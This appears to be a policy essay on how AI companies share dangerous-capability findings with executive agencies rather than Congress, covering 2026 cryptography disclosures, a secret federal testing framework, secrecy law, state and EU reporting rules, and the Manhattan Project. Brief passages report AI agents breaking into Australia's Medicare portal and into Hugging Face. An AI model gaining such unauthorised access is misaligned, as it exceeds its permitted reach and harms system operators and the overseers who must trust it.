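The British case is useful because the pressure to exclude someone came from the recipient, although Britain is a separate state and its institute is therefore not an excluded branch in the sense used here. Anthropic and OpenAI had reasons to want British tests, including a second opinion from a much better funded laboratory. A White House office asked them to wait, and at least one of them seems to have done so. An office could also ask a company not to show a model to a Senate committee, though nothing in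 these reports suggests that any office did.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

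The dates alone do not show how much of the delay came from OpenAI failing to notice the breach and how much from failing to report it, or whether American officials heard first. It would therefore be a guess to say that OpenAI chose Washington over Canberra or kept quiet out of embarrassment. Although the breach was an incident rather than a planned disclosure, it revealed that one of the company's agents was capable of getting into a government system without anyone intending it to. The people running the portal had the most immediate use for that information, and secrecy could not have protected them from a breach that had already happened.

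### The cryptographic weaknesses

The clearest case of a developer telling a security agency and withholding the substance from nearly everyone else concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

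On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in current use. It issued a joint statement the same day with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, so at least those three offices knew by then. The companies did not say which office they had told first, but it was most likely the NSA, because it designs and approves encryption for the government's secret networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive networks to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

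Britain learned of the discovery from the US government rather than from the companies. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that its US partner had informed the agency through classified channels. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. When they asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

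Some private companies knew as well. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quoted a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something." Prince added that he couldn't yet give all the details, and he did not identify who had briefed Cloudflare. Seven other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, signed a statement with Cloudflare supporting the government's advice, but their signatures do not prove that all of them knew the details.

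Two AI companies therefore told US officials, US officials told at least one foreign agency, and an unidentified source told Cloudflare. None of the official statements mentions Congress. The intelligence committees may well have had a classified briefing, which a public warning about encryption would be unlikely to mention, but nobody has yet produced evidence of disclosure to more than one branch.

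In the same week, Anthropic went public with another discovery, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Before publishing it on 30 November, Anthropic showed the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts who could check the work and say publicly how serious it was. No equivalent group has publicly assessed the secret discovery. The difference probably has more to do with danger than with any preference for the NSA, since the secret weaknesses affect systems that people use today, while the lattice attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has built.

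The companies and agencies have not identified the affected standards or said whether the discoveries only weaken them or break them completely (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). This is a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, and online speculation about it went as far as the collapse of the main methods protecting banks and websites. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. On 5 December an American official assured reporters that people didn't need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*).

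The White House circulated the companies' statement that day, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Coordinating a public warning like this is sensible if the alternative is a repeat of the previous week. It also gives officials a say in what a private company tells the public about its own research, and their influence may go further. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the NSA's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime".

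### Why a company might tell only one office

The best-documented motive is defence. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. In the spring, sources at leading AI companies had told Axios that they wanted to get cyber tools to defenders more quickly. Companies have an interest in describing themselves this way, but their actions fit the description. The NSA can make military networks change their encryption, so a company with a vulnerability to report has a good reason to start with a security agency rather than a public announcement. It has much less reason to keep the information from others once the agency has the details.

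There is also direct evidence, from anonymous sources, that companies want to avoid tougher regulation. In Axios' account of the spring talks, the developers saw that they needed to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". This motive explains their cooperation with the executive better than it explains any silence towards Congress. A company that feared legislation would usually want to talk to legislators, and both Anthropic and OpenAI did talk to them.

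It is reasonable to infer that fear of reprisal influenced whom developers told, especially in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company before Mythos appeared, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models. A company in that position might tell a friendly official first, hoping he would defend it against an unfriendly one. Wiles's role in restoring contact is consistent with this. But no source close to Anthropic has said that it briefed anyone for protection, and it could have been mending relations only because it had a dangerous model to discuss.

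The evidence that companies disclose capabilities to win contracts is weaker still. An agency that has tried a model is more likely to buy it, and the White House guidance would have helped Anthropic sell to agencies that the Pentagon's label had deterred. But neither point shows that a company tried to win a contract by sharing capability information with one office and withholding it from another.

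In any government whose agencies disagree over who should meet with developers, telling one trusted official who can call the relevant departments is quicker than holding six meetings. An industry source complained to Axios in May about having to devise a new process with every advance in the technology. Speed probably explains some of Bessent's popularity, though this is an inference from the companies' complaints. It is a reason to tell one office *first*, but it doesn't explain why a developer still hasn't told the others after a few weeks.

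In the British case, the recorded motive was the government's, and this may be true more often than the public evidence shows. A developer willing to tell several offices may tell only one because that office asked it to. Examining only the company's motives would then miss the reason it kept quiet.

Anthropic and OpenAI clearly worried that their cryptographic findings would leak. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and exact timelines. Arithmetic can help answer the separate question of whether a fear of leaks justifies telling fewer officials.

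### How much telling more people raises the risk of a leak

Suppose each of the n people who know a secret has the same probability, p, of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that any one of them keeps quiet is 1 − p. The chance that all n keep quiet is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table assumes that p = 1% and that 300 people at the company already know about the model. Both numbers are illustrative. The 40 stands for a committee's members and cleared staff, and 535 is the number of voting members of Congress.

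| Who knows | Number of people | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gang of Eight only | 8 | 7.7% |
| One committee only | 40 | 33% |
| All of Congress only | 535 | 99.5% |
| Company staff only | 300 | 95.1% |
| Company staff and the Gang of Eight | 308 | 95.5% |
| Company staff and one committee | 340 | 96.7% |

When the 300 employees who know about the model are included, telling a committee of 40 raises the chance of a leak by only 1.6 percentage points. The risk of telling Congress looks much higher in the top three rows because they leave out those employees, but legislators can't know about a model that nobody at the company knows about.

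This holds for any p. Adding 40 people matters little when p is tiny, because hardly anyone leaks, or when p is large, because the secret would probably have come out anyway. Adding 40 people to 300 raises the chance of a leak most when p is about 0.3%, and then by less than five percentage points. Adding the Gang of Eight never raises it by more than about one point, but adding all 535 members of Congress can raise it by up to 36 points. The risk of leaks is therefore a decent reason not to tell the whole of Congress, but a poor reason not to tell a few of its members.

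The calculation assumes that officials are as discreet as employees. A chief executive might object that employees own shares in the company and could lose their jobs, while a politician can gain from a well-timed leak. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of leaking and each person on the committee has a 1% chance, telling the committee raises the risk of a leak from 26% to 50%, which would be a serious increase. But the same objection would apply to White House staff, who are also known for leaking to reporters. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to 40 organisations, which must have included many more than 40 people.

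The other doubtful assumption is that people decide independently whether to leak. People in one team hear the same news and share the same grievances, so a scandal that makes one of them want to talk may affect the others too. If the 300 employees acted as 30 groups of ten, each leaking together or not at all, the chance of a leak at p = 1% would fall from 95.1% to 26%. Adding the committee's 40 people as four more such groups would raise it to 29%, so telling the committee would still add little risk.

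However, the formula counts only people who give the secret away, and many secrets come out in pieces. Before the announcements about cryptography, clues appeared in employees' vague social media posts and in researchers' claims to have seen the findings, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. An Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement that the expert panel had not yet published. By 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, a very common form of encryption, according to Tangermann (2026), *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*. It is unclear whether those rumours came from the secret discovery, the lattice results or neither. But many of the clues came from the companies and the researchers around them, where most of the people who knew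 worked.

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p from three secrets that eventually came out: the NSA's PRISM programme for collecting internet data, unreliable forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year, far below the 1% in the table. At those rates, the chance of a leak among 340 people would be between 0.14% and 8% a year, and the 40 on the committee would account for less than one percentage point of that.

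Grimes's estimates of how often people leak could be too high or too low. He studied only secrets that came out, which would tend to raise the estimates. He also counted roughly everyone who could have known, including something like the NSA's whole workforce for PRISM, which would lower them. Engineers who post about their work and have friends at rival companies may leak more readily than career intelligence officers. I would trust his estimates more as a warning that 1% could be far too high than as a forecast for an AI company.

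These figures don't separate harmful leaks from merely inconvenient ones. A newspaper story that a company can automate most AI research would annoy its executives and perhaps encourage its competitors, but they could not learn from it how to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disclosed that the cryptographic weaknesses exist but withheld the mathematics. A company could likewise tell a committee at least that it has a capability, without explaining how to reproduce it.

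## Rules that keep the information inside the executive

Suppose that before meeting the adviser, the company in the hypothetical had tested how well its model could hack. Its engineers built ten practice networks resembling a bank's, and the model broke into nine without help. While only the company has this result, it can do nearly anything with it. Its employees have probably signed confidentiality agreements, but the chief executive could post the result online or show it to a senator that afternoon. Once an agency also has the result, an official who thinks a Senate committee should see it has to consider several rules.

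### From the company to the NSA

The main route into government for such a result is section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security develop and maintain the classified tests used to decide whether a model is a covered frontier model. The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon representatives. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role in the section as a whole, but the NSA director need not consult it about the threshold.

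The order also allows agencies to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, took this to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate. The wording allows that reading, although the phrase "such a determination" more naturally refers to the threshold. If Budd is right, one official decides both which models meet the threshold and who outside government sees their assessments.

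The same section called for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the public may wait longer for the model than they do. Government access must meet requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements seem meant mainly to protect the developer from careless or disloyal officials, but they would also make an official hesitate to show the nine-out-of-ten result to a committee.

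A developer could reasonably question how voluntary the framework is. Section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model, but Commerce used other powers to impose its export licence on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. The department gave the company ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief in the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the framework. Two weeks later, at the government's request and without any public order, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners that the government had vetted.

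Section 3 names ten executive officials and gives Congress no role. It makes no one responsible for briefing a congressional committee, though it doesn't forbid anyone to do so. A separate statute requires intelligence agencies, including the NSA, to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of their intelligence activities. The NSA could argue that testing a commercial model before its release is not an intelligence activity.

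The national security adviser is not among the ten officials either. The half-hour meeting in the hypothetical would have taken place outside this process, and section 3 would not require the adviser to tell the NSA about it.

### A finished framework that few people have read

An official told Axios that the White House had met its 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, White House staff went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the invited companies were relying partly on memory a month later, according to *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026).

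Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), these people described a covered frontier model as one with state-of-the-art capabilities, national security risks and weights that the developer doesn't release. The framework apparently doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". This seems inconsistent with the order, which relies on a threshold for cyber abilities. The classified tests may make the definition more precise, but only people who have seen them would know.

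During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several offices would take part, so more people might see the hacking result than if the NSA worked alone, but the logs would make it easier to trace anyone who passed it on. The sources also mentioned limits on employees' access to the models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the company's own employees. If so, the review could briefly stop a developer from using its unreleased model to build the next one, which would matter a great deal to the company in the hypothetical.

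The White House has given little explanation for not publishing. The official who spoke to Axios in August said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which restates the decision more than it explains it. Semafor asked for the reasons when reporting *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, but the White House did not respond. Officials had meanwhile told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

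A columnist for Semafor offered a better defence, arguing that the review is useful mainly because it gives the government a head start on new capabilities for attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. That is a good reason to hide the test questions. A developer that knew them could train its model to pass, or to score just below the threshold, and a foreign service could learn what worries the NSA. It is a much weaker reason to hide how a company applies, which offices take part or what they promise to keep confidential. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

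Secrecy may also undermine the framework's purpose. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer their models for a review they know little about. According to Protect Democracy, California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

In September the government released 132 pages of records in response to the lawsuit, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed who has access to it among the things outsiders did not know. Around the end of October the National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over key documents, according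 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

Until June, legislators could learn something about new models from CAISI's reports, such as its 1 May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Then the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal story.

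On 26 June Senator Budd wrote to National Cyber Director Cairncross and science adviser Kratsios to object. He supported a role for the NSA, but thought that open findings helped other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked only that the White House let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Much of his case was about competition with China, so the president's opponents are clearly not the only people who want to know what models can do.

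An instruction was enough to stop the reports because no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out. The centre's agreements with developers didn't guarantee publication either. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service noted that they didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. Commerce had renegotiated both agreements by May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

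The pause in publishing has outlasted its stated reason. Agencies had to finish the tests and the framework by 1 August, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found that the centre was still not publishing its research in November. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October Scale, a partner of the centre, released DualChem, a set of chemistry tests to help agencies judge a model's risks. A senator can learn from these tests which dangers the government is looking for, but they don't replace the centre's own findings about particular models.

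### Whether the government can classify the company's result

Officials can mark the company's hacking result "secret" only if it meets the conditions in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. It must also fall into one of eight categories, such as technology that bears on national security, and an authorised official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. Officials may not classify information to hide a crime or a mistake, or to prevent embarrassment.

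The engineers in the hypothetical ran their own test on their own model, so their result does not meet the ownership condition. If NSA staff repeated the test during the 30 days, they could classify what they found. They could also classify a result the company produced for them under contract.

It is less clear whether officials could classify a copy of the company's own report kept in an NSA safe. The government possesses the copy, but the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and the NSA did not originate the report. Officials could still classify their own memo about it.

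The NSA's decisions could also reveal roughly where the secret threshold is. Suppose the NSA tells the company that this model is covered but an older one, which broke into six of the ten networks, is not. If the NSA's tests resemble the company's, anyone who knows both scores and both decisions can work out that the threshold is above six and no higher than nine. Officials can classify a combination of harmless facts if together they reveal something that needs protection. The company could then tell a committee its scores, but perhaps not the NSA's decisions.

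Classification binds officials and anyone else who agrees to protect the information in return for seeing it. A developer's employees with security clearances can't repeat what the NSA tells them, but their clearances don't make the company's earlier research classified. Two older laws can also restrict private work. The Atomic Energy Act restricts certain nuclear weapons information from the moment it exists, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Neither would cover the hacking result unless the company tried to patent something.

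This may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government on what to disclose about the cryptographic weaknesses. Officials probably relied on persuasion, with export controls as a possible threat, because they could not simply have classified mathematics that the companies had discovered themselves.

Classification is more of an obstacle to informing Congress than a ban on it. Members need no security clearance, but their staff do. The executive also initially decides who needs to know, and presidents claim a constitutional power over classified information that Congress has never fully accepted. An agency would find it awkward to refuse the intelligence committees on these grounds, because they regularly handle classified material, but easier to refuse a member of the agriculture committee.

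### Trade secrets and requests for records

A journalist could ask the NSA for the company's report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to agency records, subject to nine exemptions. One exemption covers classified information, and another covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has obtained from outside the government.

In 2019 the Supreme Court considered this second exemption after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops earned from food stamps. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when the owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The framework's nondisclosure terms could provide such an assurance. The company would also have to keep the result private, since the NSA would struggle to call it confidential after the company had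 published it.

The exemption fits less well when the government runs the tests itself, because the findings do not come from outside the government. An agency might still withhold the parts that reveal the company's information, or rely on the separate exemption for internal deliberations.

These exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't generally forbid it to release them. The Trade Secrets Act, however, forbids federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An employee who does so faces up to a year in prison and loses the job. The act doesn't stop a company from disclosing its own secrets.

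Neither law gives an agency much basis for refusing a congressional committee. The Freedom of Information Act expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, although the Justice Department applies this only to committees and whole chambers, not to members who request information on their own. In 1976 the oil company Ashland tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving the company's natural gas data to a House subcommittee, but the federal appeals court in Washington let the commission hand it over.

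The adviser's records in the hypothetical would be harder to obtain than the NSA's. The same court ruled in 1996 that the National Security Council is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could not use the act to get the council's notes of the meeting, though a senator who knew about the meeting could still ask for them.

### Reports to Commerce and warnings about cyber threats

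In October 2023 President Biden required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which made this reporting voluntary again.

Under the Defense Production Act, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose what it reported unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who breaks this rule can go to prison, but the company remains free to disclose the information. The rule applies to information already collected, so revoking Biden's order did not open the old reports to the public. It makes no explicit exception for Congress, but the Ashland decision suggests that a committee would have a good case for seeing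 the reports.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share warnings about cyber threats. It also exempts the warnings from freedom-of-information requests and limits agencies' use of them to regulate the company that sent them. If the hypothetical model had found a flaw in real banking software, the company could report the flaw under this law. The law less clearly covers the nine-out-of-ten score, which measures what a model can do rather than describing a particular threat.

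The administration relies on this law for Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. According to Protect Democracy, a senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law's protections. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps the protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and that banks and utilities are asking for an extension through 2035. If Congress lets the protections lapse, companies may share less with the executive without necessarily telling legislators more.

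| Rule | Whom it restricts | Does it keep information from Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure terms of the 2026 framework | Officials with access to the model; perhaps the company too | They could not override a valid subpoena, but an agency might cite them to delay |
| Classification | Officials, and company staff who accept classified information | Not lawfully in every case, but the executive controls how much members see |
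| Freedom-of-information exemptions | Nobody; they let an agency refuse a request | Not from committees; a single member may have to ask like anyone else |
| Trade Secrets Act | Federal employees | Probably not, if a committee asks |
| Defense Production Act | Officials who hold companies' reports | Probably not, though its text makes no exception for Congress |
| Cyber-threat sharing law | Agencies that receive the warnings | No |

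A committee that wants the hacking result would therefore do better to ask the company than the NSA. None of these rules stops the company from handing over its own test results, unless it has signed an agreement not to. An agency that received the same request would consult its lawyers and have several plausible reasons to delay.

### Laws that name an executive recipient

Some newer laws specify which office developers must inform. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response under the governor. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The hacking result might well appear in one of these summaries, even if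 the company never released the model. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that reached the same ability with less computing would not have to report on that model.

The state legislature gets less information. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must send it and the governor an annual report that combines the details of the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. A legislator could learn from this report that three serious incidents had occurred, but not that all three involved the same company. The office may also choose to pass on individual incident reports after weighing trade secrets and security. The incident reports and the risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

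SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State laws did not cover the break-in, according to Axios. California's definition of an incident relies heavily on death or injury, and it covers a model that deceives its developer mainly when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The federal framework would not have informed the public either, since it has no process for public incident reports.

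Amendments to New York's RAISE Act reduced the number of state bodies that will receive incident reports directly. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have sent the reports to both the state's homeland security division and the attorney general, whom New Yorkers elect separately from the governor. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the amended law sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours. The attorney general can still sue developers but will not receive every report directly. The new office is to issue annual reports. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how much information will reach legislators.

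In the European Union, the recipient is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Officials who receive the information are bound by confidentiality rules, and the European Parliament does not automatically get a copy. But the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk. A member of parliament can use the list to see which companies to ask about, while a US senator could not learn this from a classified threshold. These duties may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and the model in the hypothetical might never appear on the list.

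An American developer that sells in Europe may have to follow both US and EU rules. Conner asked whether the White House framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, but nobody outside the process can tell without the text. If the framework's nondisclosure terms also cover test results, a developer could be required to send the EU's AI Office a report that it has promised the US government not to share.

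## How the Manhattan Project was kept from Congress

Most of these rules did not exist during the Second World War, when the US executive kept a much larger secret from Congress. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Congress approved the money, but almost none of its 531 members knew it was for an atomic weapon until the first bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945.

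### Paying for the bomb without asking

In October 1941 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research, to find out what a bomb would cost, and indicated that he would find the money. The following March he sent Bush a note requiring "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *Documents from Restricted Data* how officials came to read this as an order to hide even the fact that there was a secret project, which would make it what Pozen calls a deep secret.

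Wellerstein also explains that the project's leaders feared Congress because it could stop the American bomb by cutting the money or forcing a public debate. The Germans probably couldn't stop it even if they found out about it.

The Army took over the project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. His rule was that each person should know only what his job required. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, he applied it to the executive departments, the military and Congress. Nobody was to have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position".

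Funding was not a problem at first, because Congress had already appropriated money under broad headings. The War Department drew on funds for the Army's Corps of Engineers and on "Expediting Production", a name that suggested getting munitions to the front sooner. Robert Patterson, the under secretary who supervised the "Expediting Production" fund, described both sources in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945).

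Patterson's memorandum suggests that more legislators knew about the project than the handful in the usual account. He and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had testified off the record to House members in closed sessions. Officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to the subcommittee on military appropriations and explained that it was the reason for the large requests under the two headings. Patterson did not say when these sessions began. The headings hid the project from anyone who only read the bills, but some members of the subcommittee knew that the headings were hiding something.

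### The two briefings of 1944

Drawing on existing funds worked only while the sums were modest. In early 1944 the project's leaders estimated they would need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning that July. They consulted Roosevelt, who told Bush, Marshall and Secretary of War Henry Stimson to brief the leaders of both parties in each house.

On 18 February, Stimson, Bush and Marshall met in the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, with Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. Stimson went through the project's history and its cost so far, and estimated the total. Bush explained the science and how destructive a bomb would probably be, and Marshall described how it might help win the war. The legislators promised their full support and said they would get the money through committee without revealing what it was for.

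In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the senior members of the subcommittee that handled military spending, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who investigated the episode, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that one of the four was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in a memoir that he had never heard of fission before the meeting.

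Edmondson noticed that officials told legislators that Congress was an equal branch they naturally had to consult. In private, by her paraphrase, they said that they needed money and supposed they would have to tell someone in Congress. The timing supports her account, since *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945) dates the decision to move towards building three major plants to December 1942, fourteen months before Rayburn heard about the bomb. Rayburn could in theory have refused the money, but only by stopping work on those plants in the middle of a war.

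According to Edmondson, Congress approved $800 million for the project in 1944 under "Expediting Production". The project's leaders had estimated that they would need at least $600 million. She read the floor debates in both houses and found that nobody asked about the money, though one senator objected to an unrelated provision. It isn't clear whether the seven congressional leaders who knew about the project had quietened their colleagues in advance or nobody noticed. The second is plausible, since the whole project cost less than 1% of the roughly $300 billion that the United States spent on the war.

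The seven may not all have kept the secret. Rayburn told a historian that he once saw one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write the story, and the reporter didn't. The anecdote comes from Rayburn himself and flatters him, but if it is true, one legislator in seven gave the secret away, which is some support for Groves's view of Congress.

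### Two members who asked

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that looked for waste and profiteering in war production. In 1943 he came across a plant near Pasco, Washington, which was to make plutonium for the bomb, and asked its managers to testify. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him on 17 June and asked him not to inquire into the plant, and Truman agreed, according to History.com's *FDR’s secretary of war stifles Truman’s inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009).

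Popular accounts tend to end there, but the committee apparently remained interested in the plant. Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. The government's Office of Censorship got the story withdrawn before it spread far. In his 1945 memorandum, Patterson recalled that the committee had at one time decided to visit Pasco, and that the department had refused. He gave no date, so the refusal could have come before or after Stimson's call, but either way it took more than that one friendly conversation to keep the committee out.

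Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. He paid for his own trips to military sites to look for waste. Around the start of 1944, officials talked him out of visiting the project's site in Tennessee. On 23 February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard the scientists had sold Roosevelt on "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. He threatened to oppose the War Department's budget and make the rumours public unless someone told him more.

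His timing was good because the War Department was short of "Expediting Production" money and had just asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other funds into it. In a closed session, officials had told the subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but declined to answer several other questions. The House was due to debate the request the following Wednesday.

On Saturday 24 February, Patterson and Groves met Engel in the office of John Taber, another Republican on the committee. Patterson told Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. He also told the congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project. He may have said this to end the questions, but under Groves's rule it could have been true. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out what the department was spending public money on and would demand an investigation.

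Patterson reported all this to Stimson the next day. He described "a growing restlessness and impatience among Members of Congress" over the project's size and cost, and over not being able to learn officially what it was. He recommended showing Engel roughly what the department had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. He also suggested letting congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives, all known for their discretion, to see the main sites.

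Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel not to object on the floor, in return for a promise that he could visit some "outside installations". Roosevelt's death in April delayed the trip, but Truman approved it. In May, Groves guided five members of the Appropriations Committee, including Engel and Taber, around the Tennessee site for two days. They came back ready to support the next budget. No delegation of senators saw any of the plants until after Japan surrendered.

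Groves told the story differently in 1965. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he recalled Engel threatening to make a speech on the floor of the Senate, but Engel was a member of the House and could not have spoken there. Groves said that he and Stimson spent an afternoon drafting a letter that "worked beautifully". The letter may have helped, but the official history credits Taber's mediation and the promised visit. Groves also wrote that the visitors were so impressed by Oak Ridge, the town on the Tennessee site, that they asked if he needed more money. Edmondson, who could find no record of what Engel thought, advises caution about such claims. Wellerstein writes that Stimson did not waver and that Engel eventually went along, which slightly oversimplifies the outcome, because Engel did get his visit.

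### What Truman knew as vice president

Truman became vice president in January 1945 and president on 12 April. In those twelve weeks nobody briefed him on the physics, the total cost or the plan to use the bomb that summer. He had, however, picked up a rumour about the project. In July 1943 he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a federal judge and former senator, that he had heard the Pasco plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion.

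The previous vice president, Henry Wallace, had known far more. He heard about the research in July 1941 and joined the small group that advised Roosevelt on atomic policy, along with Stimson, Marshall, Bush and the chemist James Conant. Wallace's access came from Roosevelt's personal choice to include him rather than from the office, so Truman did not inherit it when he became vice president.

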